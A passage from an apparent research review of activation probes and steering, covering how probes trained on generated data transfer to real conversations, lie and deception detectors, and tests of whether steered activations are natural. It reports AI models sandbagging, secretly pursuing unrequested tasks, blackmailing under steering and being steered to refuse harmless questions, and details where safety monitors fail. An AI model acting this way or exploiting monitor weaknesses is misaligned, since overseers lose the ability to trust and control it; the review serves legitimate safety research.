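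On 47,274 documents from outside the story set, the vectors generally activated on emotional passages, but the activation rarely peaked on an emotion word. Hollowell looked at the 20 documents that activated each vector most strongly, 3,420 in total. The vector's emotion word appeared in 148 of them, and the activation peaked on it in only nine. About half of all peaks were on numerals, punctuation, spaces or words such as "the", although random directions peaked there even more often (66%). The vectors therefore don't just detect the banned words.

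The vectors may have picked up other vocabulary because of the ban. The prompt told Claude to convey emotions through things like physical sensations, and the vectors for 16 fear-related emotions shared most of the passages that activated them most strongly. Hollowell describes them as behaving, at the extreme, like a single detector of a racing heart. If the prompt is the reason, which nobody has tested, these vectors might miss fear in people who don't mention their bodies.

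### Controls to expect

Static word vectors take little compute and need no access to the model, so a study that reports a high AUROC on generated text should also report the word vectors' score on the same text. It should include examples in which the meaning changes but nearly all the words stay the same, as in the redirected insults. Sharing the stories lets other researchers run these checks.

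At least two models should write the stories, and if the study compares readers, each reader should read every set. Cost is not much of an obstacle, since Scherbakov and colleagues paid roughly $500 for two million stories from two generators. The directions they derived from one generator's stories had a median AUROC of 0.993 to 0.998 on the other's. This suggests that the directions don't depend much on habits that only one generator has, but the test can't detect habits that both share.

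Before attributing a difference to the writer, researchers should check how much two batches by the same writer differ. Scherbakov and colleagues found that directions from separate batches of eight stories per side had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47, although they separated new stories with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93. With 500 stories per side, the similarity was above 0.99. Van der Ben and colleagues had only nine stories per emotion from each writer, and both readers saw the same nine, so a second batch would help check the arousal result.

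Human-written text is the only one of these controls that removes the generator altogether. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) extracts directions for eight emotions from 7,417 GoEmotions comments. The comments aren't matched by topic, so a direction for grief may partly represent whatever grieving people on Reddit tend to discuss. If directions from matched stories and from human comments agree, neither the generator's style nor the comments' topics can easily explain the agreement.

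## Measuring how well synthetic training data transfers to real text

A probe can work on stories from several generators and still fail on the conversations people have with a deployed model. This matters most in monitoring, where a developer wants a probe to flag rare events, such as a lie or a request for help with a cyberattack. Natural examples are scarce, and someone has to find and label them, so developers usually have a language model write the training examples.

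### Training on generated conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise "high-stakes" interactions, in which a model's output could lead to serious harm. They had GPT-4o invent situations and write messages about each one in different tones, lengths, styles and languages. Their first attempts relied too heavily on a few telling words, so they also removed messages that a word-count classifier could label from such words alone.

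The probes take the activations of Llama-3.3-70B as input. The main probe had an average AUROC of 0.916 on six other datasets, five of which were natural text such as medical notes and chatbot conversations. Adding 32 samples from the same sources as the test data improved the probes. The generated data was still useful when 256 such samples were available.

An AUROC of 0.916 can still mean many false alarms when the event is rare. With the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. Half the conversations in each test set were high-stakes. If only one in 1,000 were high-stakes in real use, 100,000 conversations would produce 43 correct alarms and 999 false ones. The test sets also left out conversations whose stakes GPT-4o rated as ambiguous, which real traffic will contain. And since GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test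 data, the probes may partly have learned how GPT-4o labels stakes, although human annotators largely agreed with its labels.

### Holding out whole kinds of data

Randomly held-out examples come from the same generator and prompt as the training data, so a test of transfer has to hold out an entire category of data, such as one source, format or type of lie.

A probe can transfer to new subjects and still depend on the format of its training data. *Rift* (2026) describes a lie probe for a small model. The probe was trained on questions about one subject and tested on two others, and all six pairings of subjects gave an AUROC of 1.000. But for every subject, the lies followed a prompt proposing a fiction game and the honest answers followed a short, direct question, so a probe that detected the game would also have scored 1.000.

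When a probe fails on a new kind of input, the model's activations may not contain the information, or the training data may have led the probe to the wrong direction. Training a second probe on the target data helps distinguish these cases. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) gives an example from Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies. Only a probe trained on the benchmark itself detected lies in replies to questions about hazardous subjects, so the activations did contain a usable signal. But the second probe's score can be too high a standard for the first, because a probe trained on the target data can also learn that data's shortcuts, as the horse probes in image networks seem to have done with fields.

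Training and test data can also differ in length. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that a Google DeepMind team trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained most of the probes only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. The test data also included requests placed before, after or among whole code repositories, in prompts of up to about a million tokens.

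| Probe | Long prompts in training | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | No | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | No | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention | Yes | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention within short windows | No | 3.0% | 1.2% |

An attention probe takes a weighted average over all tokens, so a million tokens of harmless code can outweigh one harmful request. Adding long prompts to the training data fixed this problem but made training 22 times as expensive. Averaging within windows of ten tokens and keeping the highest result worked almost as well without any long training data. Some failures to transfer therefore come from how the probe combines tokens rather than from a wrong concept. No probe was best on every kind of test data, and Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation needs both a suitable probe design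 and diverse training data.

### How many samples, and of how many kinds

"Diverse" is hard to act on without knowing how many kinds to include and how many samples of each. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured this for three concepts:

- **High-stakes**: whether the situation is high-stakes, tested on four of McKenzie and colleagues' datasets.
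- **Harmful**: whether the assistant's reply could harm a person, tested on four datasets that include everyday dilemmas and dangerous requests.
- **Instruction-following**: whether the reply does what the user asked, tested on six datasets. Each contains one type of failure, such as refusing a harmless question or contradicting a document the user supplied.

The fourteen test sets contain 6,462 conversations. Four language models generated the training data, and the main probes read the activations of Gemma-3-27B. For each generator, Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 samples, drawing eight different subsets at each size. A general prompt gave the generator only a definition of the concept and an example. A detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets, one kind for each set.

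The table shows the AUROC averaged over the four generators. The last column is for probes trained on the test distributions themselves.

| Concept | General prompt, 80 samples | General, 590 | Detailed prompt, 80 samples | Detailed, 590 | Trained on target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Harmful | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Instruction-following | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

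The ceiling is about 0.98 for every concept, so the activations contain the information the probes need, and the gaps come from the generated data. With general prompts, instruction-following probes reached only 0.71. More generated data can also lower scores. With Llama-3.3-70B as the generator, the instruction-following score fell from 0.78 at 80 samples to 0.71 at 590.

Probes sometimes transferred better to natural text than to synthetic text. With detailed prompts, high-stakes probes scored between 0.96 and 0.98 on the three natural test sets but 0.82 on ToolACE, the one synthetic set. Labelling errors may explain part of the lower ToolACE score, because a language model that audited the disputed labels rejected about a fifth of them.

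### Half-gain size

To compare how fast the probes learn, Checkervarty fitted each learning curve with the formula

*A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (m/n)ᵏ)*

Here *A(n)* is the AUROC after *n* samples, *L* is where the curve starts, *U* is the level it approaches, and *k* sets how steeply it rises. When *n* equals the half-gain size *m*, the fraction is one half, so the probe has made half of its eventual gain. If a curve rises from 0.5 towards 0.9 with *m* = 20 and *k* = 1, the probe reaches 0.70 at 20 samples, 0.82 at 80 and 0.86 at 180.

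A probe with a small half-gain size approaches its final level quickly, but that level may be poor. For example, a curve that climbs from 0.5 to 0.6 and then levels off can have a half-gain size of 10.

The median half-gain size was 22 samples for the high-stakes and harmful concepts, and 164 for instruction-following. Across four probed models, the choice of test set explained 42% to 45% of the variation in half-gain size (on a log scale), mostly because the test sets belonged to different concepts. The generator, the probed model and the prompt together explained less than 10%. The medians are more reliable than the individual estimates, because the plausible range spans more than a factor of ten for a third of the curves.

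### Whether one kind of conversation covers another

Instruction-following might need more data because each kind is harder to learn, or because learning one kind doesn't help with the others. To find out which, Checkervarty trained three sets of probes for each test set: one on the matching kind alone, one on a mix of all kinds, and one on all kinds except the matching one.

The transfer measure, *T*, is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind of sample and scored on the other kinds in the same collection. It needs no test set, so anyone with a generated dataset sorted into kinds can compute it. Checkervarty also repeated the whole analysis with "real" samples, meaning conversations from the same sources as the test sets. Not all of these are natural. For example, ToolACE is synthetic, and some of the instruction-following failures are templated refusals.

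| Concept | Samples | Half-gain size, matching kind only | Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | Gain kept without the matching kind | *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | Generated | 7 | 8 | 95% | 0.98 |
| High-stakes | Real | 12 | 16 | 95% | 0.87 |
| Harmful | Generated | 7 | 18 | 90% | 0.86 |
| Harmful | Real | 9 | 20 | 76% | 0.75 |
| Instruction-following | Generated | 11 | 117 | 67% | 0.80 |
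| Instruction-following | Real | 17 | 75 | 51% | 0.59 |

Given samples of the right kind, probes learn all three concepts at roughly the same speed. Mixing the kinds makes little difference for high-stakes, because a surgical note is nearly as useful as a chatbot conversation for learning to judge chatbot conversations. It slows learning for instruction-following, where training a probe to spot needless refusals does little to help it spot replies that contradict a document, so most of a mixed set is of little use for any one kind. Checkervarty estimates that this weaker transfer between kinds accounts for 79% of the gap in half-gain size between instruction-following and the other concepts on generated samples, and 66% on real ones.

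A probe's *T* between generated kinds can be higher than its score on real text. When Checkervarty scored the same single-kind probes on the test sets, the scores fell from 0.98, 0.86 and 0.80 to 0.80, 0.73 and 0.66. Probes trained on a single kind of real sample scored 0.87, 0.74 and 0.63 on the same sets, so the generated samples were clearly worse only for high-stakes. A likely reason for the higher scores among generated kinds is that one model wrote all of them and portrays the concept similarly in each.

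### Deciding what to generate

The measure can guide a generation budget before any real conversations are available:

1. List the *K* kinds of conversation that the concept covers.
2. Generate labelled samples of every kind, and record which kind each belongs to.
3. Train a probe on each kind, score it on the others, and take the median as *T*.
4. Estimate how many mixed samples do the work of one sample of the right kind: *R* = 1 + 2(*K* − 1)(1 − *T*).

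If the kinds are interchangeable, *T* and *R* are both 1. If training the probe on one kind doesn't help it classify the others, *T* is 0.5 and *R* is *K*. The formula is a straight line between these two cases.

The half-gain size of the whole set is *R* times the 7 to 17 samples that a single kind needs. For example, five kinds with a *T* of 0.7 give an *R* of 3.4 and a half-gain size of about 24 to 58 samples. If *k* is 1, four times as many samples (roughly 95 to 230) would give 80% of the gain.

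Such estimates are rough, and generated data can make them too low. For instruction-following, the generated samples give an *R* of 3.0, which implies a half-gain size of about 33, but the measured median was 117. The real samples imply 87, much closer to the measured 75. It is therefore better to compute *T* from real conversations when a few dozen labelled ones of each kind are available. The measure also ranks concepts better than it ranks kinds within a concept, so it isn't useful for deciding which kinds should get the most samples, and giving each an equal share is a reasonable default.

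When a probe's score levels off well below the maximum, adding more training samples of the same kind won't help. Probes trained on real samples of the matching kind came within 0.01 of a perfect score, while those trained on generated samples of that kind levelled off at medians between 0.84 and 0.96. A better prompt can narrow this gap. Checkervarty had Claude Opus 5 read six of the test sets and write five different prompts for each. The best and worst prompts for a test set differed in AUROC by 0.01 to 0.23. Data from the best prompts matched or beat every earlier dataset on their test sets, but writing those prompts required access to the target data.

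Using several generators is a less reliable fix. Pooling small sets from all four raised the high-stakes score from 0.84 to 0.94, but the pooled set was also four times as large. For instruction-following, the pool did worse than Llama-3.3-70B's samples alone on four of the six test sets. Pooling also can't add a kind of failure that none of the generators wrote.

### Two results on deception

Deception is a harder case, and the published results seem to contradict each other. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple contrasts, such as the same statement under an instruction to be honest and under an instruction to deceive. They tested the probes on more realistic scenarios, including role-play, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by a model), and found AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999.

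A 2026 cross-dataset test reused the replies from those three scenarios, training a separate probe on each scenario and testing it on the other two. The average AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91 within a scenario but 0.47 across scenarios, slightly worse than guessing.

| | Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Cross-dataset test |
|---|---|---|
| Probed model | Llama-3.3-70B | Five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters |
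| Training data | Simple contrasts | Replies from one scenario |
| Test data | Realistic scenarios | Replies from the other two scenarios |
| Author of the test replies | The probed model | Llama-3.3-70B |
| AUROC on the new data | 0.96–0.999 | 0.47 on average |

The results don't directly contradict each other, because the experiments differed in nearly everything except the test replies. Model size probably matters, since Checkervarty found that scores were lower on smaller models and that instruction-following was not learnable at all on a 1-billion-parameter model. The small models were also processing deceptive replies they had not written. Recognising sandbagging may require information about whether an answer is wrong, and a small model may lack that information for a question that Llama-3.3-70B can answer.

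In training data built from simple contrasts, the statement stays the same, so its content cancels out. In scenarios, honest and deceptive replies can differ in length, tone and subject, and the probe may learn any of these. The reply formats also differ, with free text for role-play and multiple-choice answers for sandbagging.

Probes trained on role-play did worst on sandbagging, with AUROCs from 0.16 to 0.27. They consistently ranked honest replies above deceptive ones, which a probe that had learned nothing wouldn't do. A misleading side feature could produce this. Suppose an activation has one number for deception and one for some other feature, such as a theatrical tone:

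| | Honest reply | Deceptive reply | Scores on the direction (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 0 and 5 |
| Sandbagging | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 and 1 |

The difference of means on role-play is (1, 2). This direction includes deception, but on sandbagging the other feature outweighs deception and reverses the ranking. Flipping the direction's sign would help on sandbagging, but nobody could know to flip it without labelled sandbagging examples.

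Experiments on other lie probes suggest what such features might be. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) uses test sets in which a probe that relies on a suspected shortcut would mislabel replies. In one, the model has to answer sums in square brackets, and the possible replies to 7 + 6 are "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All eight earlier probes evaluated failed at least one of three such tests, and many tracked obedience to instructions or how likely the model was to give the reply. Simple contrasts between honest and deceptive replies don't remove this problem, because the instruction to deceive is enough to identify the deceptive ones.

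Transfer can also be uneven in a large model. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B on plain true and false statements. The probes worked on most of the scenario datasets, which fits the high scores for simple contrasts, but scored only about 0.55 on lies told to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the types of data together did well on every type. The model therefore has a direction that works across these types, though training on a single type often fails to find it.

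*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares how well probes built from different prompts perform on ten deception datasets. Even choosing the best prompt for each dataset in hindsight gave an average AUROC of only 0.797.

Running the cross-dataset test on Llama-3.3-70B, and training the small models on simple contrasts, would show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the training data.

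### Detectors trained on a model's own lies

Many deception datasets contain lies that the studied model didn't write and might never tell. If this is why detectors fail to transfer, training on a model's own lies should help. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*.

The team first asked a model a question neutrally to find out what it believed, then asked again under pressure, for example by giving it the role of a company's spokesperson. They treated an answer that contradicted the earlier one as a candidate lie and had GPT-5 check it. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings, from eight families of models. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, training on half the types of lie and testing on the other half.

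The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types included in training, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on new types, barely better than asking the model without any fine-tuning. Combining more datasets didn't improve transfer to new types. Transfer seemed to depend on surface similarity. Detectors trained on a model's false claims that it couldn't do a text-based drawing task worked fairly well on deliberately bad chess, where the model also pretends to be unable to do something, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play.

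So training on a model's own lies was not enough to make a detector general. But these detectors were fine-tuned models, and Hopkins and colleagues say that methods based on a model's internal representations, such as probes, may do better. The lies were also natural only in that the model wrote them, since the situations that prompted them were contrived.

The labels are also uncertain. GPT-5's check changed about 25% of them, and 46% in the setting where models judged text presented as their own. A model playing a spokesperson may not be lying in the usual sense, and a model that changes its answer under pressure may have been unsure. It may also be unable to identify why it gave an answer, in which case training could not teach it to report the reason. A detector trained on mislabelled examples could learn to recognise each setting's typical wording, and would then score well on familiar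 types of example and poorly on new ones.

The failure of combined datasets is compatible with the success of Ying and colleagues' combined probe, which was trained on every type of lie it was tested on. Ying and colleagues showed that one direction can work for many known types, while Hopkins and colleagues tested whether training on several known types produces a detector that works on an unknown one.

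Other evidence suggests that probes trained on unnatural data can still transfer. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data. Most are existing datasets with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by a true or false reply. The texts are largely artificial, and other models wrote nearly all of them. The best probe nevertheless reached an AUROC of 0.987 at detecting when AI agents were secretly working on tasks their users hadn't requested, in test runs the agents had produced themselves.

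Performance was still improving when the training set reached about 153,000 transcripts, whereas Checkervarty's high-stakes probes levelled off at 110 to 170 samples with detailed prompts. The test was favourable in one respect, because the agent's own instructions told it to depart from the user's request and pursue a hidden task in a staged environment. The probe did not have to detect a lie that arose unprompted in ordinary use.

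## Checking whether the activations themselves are natural

Steering a model along a concept direction alters its activations, perhaps into ones that no input would produce. Any change in behaviour may then come from parts of the network that natural inputs never engage, in which case it is weak evidence of what the direction ordinarily does. This limitation matters because researchers often offer steering as the final proof that a direction represents the concept it is labelled with. Sofroniew and colleagues, for example, steered Claude toward "desperate" and saw more blackmail.

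### A change in behaviour through a dormant pathway

Activation patching is a close relative of steering. A researcher runs a model on input A, copies the activations of one component, and pastes them into a run on input B. If the output changes to what A would have given, the component seems to carry the relevant information. A patch can also replace only the score along one direction *v* of length one:

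*a*_patched = *a*_B + (*a*_A · *v* − *a*_B · *v*) *v*

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a toy network in which this goes wrong. It turns a number *x* into three hidden numbers, (*h₁*, *h₂*, *h₃*) = (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs 2*h₂* + *h₃*, which equals *x*. Here is what happens to a run on *x* = 1 when the patch comes from a run on *x* = 5:

| Direction patched | Hidden numbers | Output |
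|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h₃* | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| *h₁* | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h₂* | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h₁* and *h₂* equally, *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The output does not depend on *h₁*, so Makelov and colleagues call that direction "causally disconnected". They call *h₂* "dormant" because it could change the output but is zero for every input. Patching along the diagonal between them uses the difference in *h₁* to move *h₂* away from zero. The output then changes exactly as if the diagonal carried the input, although in ordinary runs all the information that reaches the output goes through *h₃*.

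Patching *h₃* also creates a combination of hidden values that no input produces, since *h₁* and *h₃* are always equal in natural runs. This mismatch is harmless because the output doesn't depend on *h₁*. The problem with (3, 2, 1) is that *h₂* is no longer zero.

Steering is even more vulnerable to this problem than patching. Patching along *h₂* alone doesn't change the output, because *h₂* has the same value in both runs, but adding 1 to *h₂* raises the output by 2.

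Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model picks the name partly by its position, so the team patched activations between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names. This should make the model choose "John".

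They looked in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, and in the MLP in layer 8, a block of 3,072 neurons that earlier research had found to contribute little to this task. In each place, they searched for the direction whose patch changed the answer most. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

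| What the patch replaced | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

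Replacing the whole MLP activation with values from a real sentence slightly strengthened the preference for the correct answer, but replacing a single direction removed almost half of that preference. Most of the single direction's effect disappeared without its disconnected part, which by definition can't influence anything on its own. At least three quarters of the MLP's activation space is disconnected, because the layer's output has only 768 numbers, so a search can easily find directions that include a disconnected part. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test.

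### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group had developed the search method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that natural activations vary along whatever directions the earlier layers produce, and that these can include directions that later layers ignore. A faithful direction can therefore have a large disconnected part too. In the toy network, the part of *h₃* that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching with this part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the one direction that really carries the input.

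The 1.8 comes from leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its original length of about 0.45. A patch along a direction needs a vector of length one, and after rescaling the output is exactly 5. A footnote in the reply is wrong that rescaling makes the discrepancy larger. The test still fails in the toy network, because the misleading diagonal also gives 5 after rescaling. The network has only one output, so every direction that affects it has the same connected part. The test can tell directions apart only where the next step reads many of them, as in GPT-2.

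Wu and colleagues also regard the MLP result as too weak to need explaining. The patch changed only 4.2% of answers, and they interpret this as a failure to find any structure. Under the measure Makelov and colleagues used, a fall in the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as removing about half the preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to one signal, so three patches of this strength would reliably change the answer.

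In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks. The objection to this, which seems right, is that a direction fitted to one pair may only swap one answer for the other, and that it should have to work on facts that weren't used to fit it.

The two teams agree on more than their exchange suggests. Both find position information in the residual stream after layer 8 and hardly any in the MLP. They disagree about what to call a direction that works only under intervention. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as an interesting discovery about latent structure. Someone who defines a concept by its role on natural inputs would still count that direction as a wrong answer, and could detect it easily by comparing the patch with a replacement of the whole component.

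### Comparing lengths and angles

The simplest check on an altered activation is to compare its length and angle with natural variation. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) did this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, a study in which Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They argue that the model stores its confidence at the line break right after the answer, before the prompt asks for a rating.

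Their steering vector was the difference between the means of 25 very confident and 25 very unconfident trials. They scaled it to 3% of the length of a typical activation, then multiplied it by 2 or 5. The table's ranges for natural pairs of activations leave out the lowest and highest 5%.

| Position and strength | Cosine with the original | Natural pairs | Length relative to the original | Natural pairs |
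|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line break, 2 | 0.999 | 0.998–1.000 | 0.96–1.04 | 0.90–1.10 |
| Line break, 5 | 0.992–0.994 | 0.998–1.000 | 0.91–1.10 | 0.90–1.10 |
| Next token, 2 | 0.998–0.999 | 0.997–1.000 | 0.96–1.04 | 0.90–1.11 |
| Next token, 5 | 0.993–0.995 | 0.997–1.000 | 0.91–1.10 | 0.90–1.11 |

The paper describes all of these as "well within" the natural distribution. The lengths are, but at strength 5 every cosine is below the natural range. At the line break, the altered activation is up to about 7 degrees from the original, whereas 95% of natural pairs are within about 4 degrees of each other. The main conclusion doesn't depend on this, because weaker steering also changed the ratings.

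Steering moved the activations about equally far at the line break and at the next token, but only steering at the line break affected confidence. So a disturbance of this size isn't enough by itself to change confidence. But the control can't rule out a dormant pathway at the line break, because such a pathway would respond to movement in a particular direction, not to how far the activations move.

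Length and cosine can also miss unnatural activations when natural activations share a large common part, as these evidently do. Suppose the natural activations are (100, 3, 0) and (100, −3, 0), which have a cosine of 0.998. Changing the first to (100, 3, 5) gives a cosine of 0.999 with the original and almost the same length. The changed activation passes both checks, even though the third number is zero in every natural activation.

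In another experiment, which avoids most of this difficulty, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the entire activation at the line break with the one from a different question. Each inserted activation came from a real prompt, so only its combination with the surrounding text was unusual. Activations from low-confidence trials lowered the rating of a confident answer, and activations from high-confidence trials raised the rating of an unconfident one. Swaps between trials with similar confidence controlled for the effect of inserting content from another question.

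### Learning what natural activations look like

A more demanding check needs a model of the whole distribution of activations. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model as it processed web pages. These work like diffusion models for images, but with a list of activations in place of pixels.

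In training, the procedure mixes a natural activation *z₀* with random noise *ε* in a proportion *t* between 0 and 1:

*zₜ* = (1 − *t*) *z₀* + *tε*

The diffusion model takes only *zₜ* and *t* as input and learns to predict *ε* − *z₀*, the direction from the activation to the noise. If *z₀* is 2, *ε* is −1 and *t* is 0.5, the mixture *zₜ* is 0.5 and the correct prediction is −3. Moving from *t* = 0.5 back to *t* = 0 then gives 0.5 − 0.5 × (−3) = 2, the original value. To generate a new activation, sampling starts from pure noise and takes many small steps of this kind.

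Nobody can judge such samples by eye, so the team measured their Fréchet distance from natural activations. This distance compares the averages of two sets and how their numbers vary together. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the largest diffusion model scored 0.53, while reconstructions by a sparse autoencoder, which compresses each activation into a few active features and rebuilds it from them, scored 1.99. Two sets of natural activations differed by 0.22 through sampling alone. The diffusion model's advantage over the autoencoder was smaller for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, where it scored 5.93 and the autoencoder 6.91, with a difference of 2.60 from sampling alone.

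The researchers move a steered activation back toward natural ones by mixing it half and half with noise and letting the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps. More noise lets the diffusion model correct the activation more, but preserves less of the change made by steering. Even on natural activations, the correction raised the 8-billion-parameter model's prediction loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the autoencoder's reconstructions.

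The team tested the correction on steering toward positive sentiment, steering with 500 autoencoder directions, and steering with persona vectors for three traits. In all three tests, corrected text expressed the concept more strongly than uncorrected text at the same level of fluency. A judge model made this assessment in the last two tests. In one comparison for "evil", uncorrected steering at strength 2 and corrected steering at strength 3 both scored 34 out of 100 for fluency. Larger diffusion models helped more. Every 60-fold increase in computing power halved the gap between their training loss and its estimated floor, and steering results improved as the gap shrank.

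These gains suggest that some of the damage from strong steering comes from pushing activations out of the natural region. The correction is therefore also useful for testing a concept direction. If the steering effect remains after the correction, it is less likely to depend on an unnatural activation, although the diffusion model may itself have added something typical of the concept. If the effect disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because the noise may have erased the concept.

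Luo and colleagues model activations one token at a time, so their diffusion model can't be used to check whether an activation fits the surrounding text. For example, an activation typical of a recipe would look natural even in the middle of a legal contract. "Natural" here also means typical of web pages, which differ from conversations with an assistant.

### How the network's own layers treat an activation

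The Fréchet distance compares only the means and covariances of two sets of activations. Vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as natural activations would therefore score almost perfectly, even if natural activations have much more structure. A network's later layers respond differently to such vectors than to natural activations.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, compared natural activations with three kinds of imitation. The first had random directions and realistic lengths, the second took each number from a different natural activation, and the third, the most realistic, was sampled from a Gaussian fitted to natural activations. They passed all of these activations through the following layers and measured norm growth, which is a vector's length after those layers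 divided by its length before them.

Natural activations generally grew a little, while the imitations often shrank. A simple threshold on norm growth could therefore separate them. A further test used pairs of activations. The team moved step by step from one activation to another and measured how quickly the output changed. Between two natural activations there was usually a barrier where the output changed fast, and between two imitations there was usually none. The table gives the AUROC for telling natural activations from Gaussian imitations:

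| Model | Norm growth, best layer | Norm growth, worst layer listed | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | 0.555 | 0.963 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.997 | 0.618 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.965 | 0.478 | 0.938 |

The best layers are chosen in hindsight from more than a dozen, using 128 activations of each kind, so an analyst who picked a layer in advance should expect somewhat lower scores. The measure is almost useless in layers near the end of the Llama and Qwen models.

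As the imitations passed through more layers, their norm growth came closer to that of natural activations. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, with the layers pulling unusual activations into "basins" that natural ones occupy. The evidence is indirect, since two activations can grow at the same rate without being alike in other ways. But error correction would explain why models still produce coherent text under quite strong steering.

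The paper's "synthetic" activations are vectors that the researchers sampled, not activations from model-written text. A language model processing a model-written story computes its activations in the ordinary way. The experiment therefore doesn't show that model-written stories produce off-manifold activations, and an AUROC of 0.997 for Gaussian vectors is no reason to distrust the emotion vectors. A more relevant test would compare norm growth on model-written and human-written stories.

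Steering may work by moving activations into a different basin. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the researchers computed a refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests. They then asked the model why the sky is blue and moved the activation at the first token of its reply into the basin where refusals lie. The model refused, and the activations at later tokens tended to stay in that basin without further steering.

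If steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another, the strength needed should depend on where the activation starts. The team tested this by steering Llama from English to Chinese, choosing a strength for each token that would move its activation to the bottom of the neighbouring basin. On web text from outside the collection used for tuning, the model's most likely next token was Chinese 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. Choosing the ideal strength for every token in hindsight would have given 82.4%. The improvement is modest but supports the idea that the basins matter for behaviour.

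Error correction in later layers makes it harder to use steering as proof. A fluent reply doesn't show that the steered activation was natural, because those layers may have corrected it. If they moved it into a neighbouring basin, the behaviour may reflect everything that basin represents, including things the concept direction leaves out.

### Straight lines and curved paths

Steering moves activations in a straight line, but natural activations for an ordered concept often lie on a curve. If the seven weekdays are evenly spaced around a circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is 22% of the radius from the centre, far from every day.

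Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two routes in Llama 3.1 8B. They used questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each correct answer, fitted a smooth curve through the averages, and moved the model's activation from one answer to another along either the curve or a straight line. They then measured how far the model's output probabilities strayed from those it gives without intervention:

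| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, outputs along the curve were 2.8 times closer to natural outputs than those along the straight line. Along the curve, the most likely answer moved steadily through the days in between, while along the straight line it jumped between days that aren't adjacent. Near the middle of some straight lines, unrelated words became more likely than any single answer.

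The team also worked backwards from a natural sequence of outputs, searching for activations that would produce it without requiring those activations to follow the curve. The resulting paths matched the curve better than straight lines did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays, but only 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. The team searched only 32 dimensions, taken from the space in which they had fitted the curve, which probably improved the match.

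The same comparison worked in a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Along the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill, but along the straight line it blurred and then jumped to its destination.

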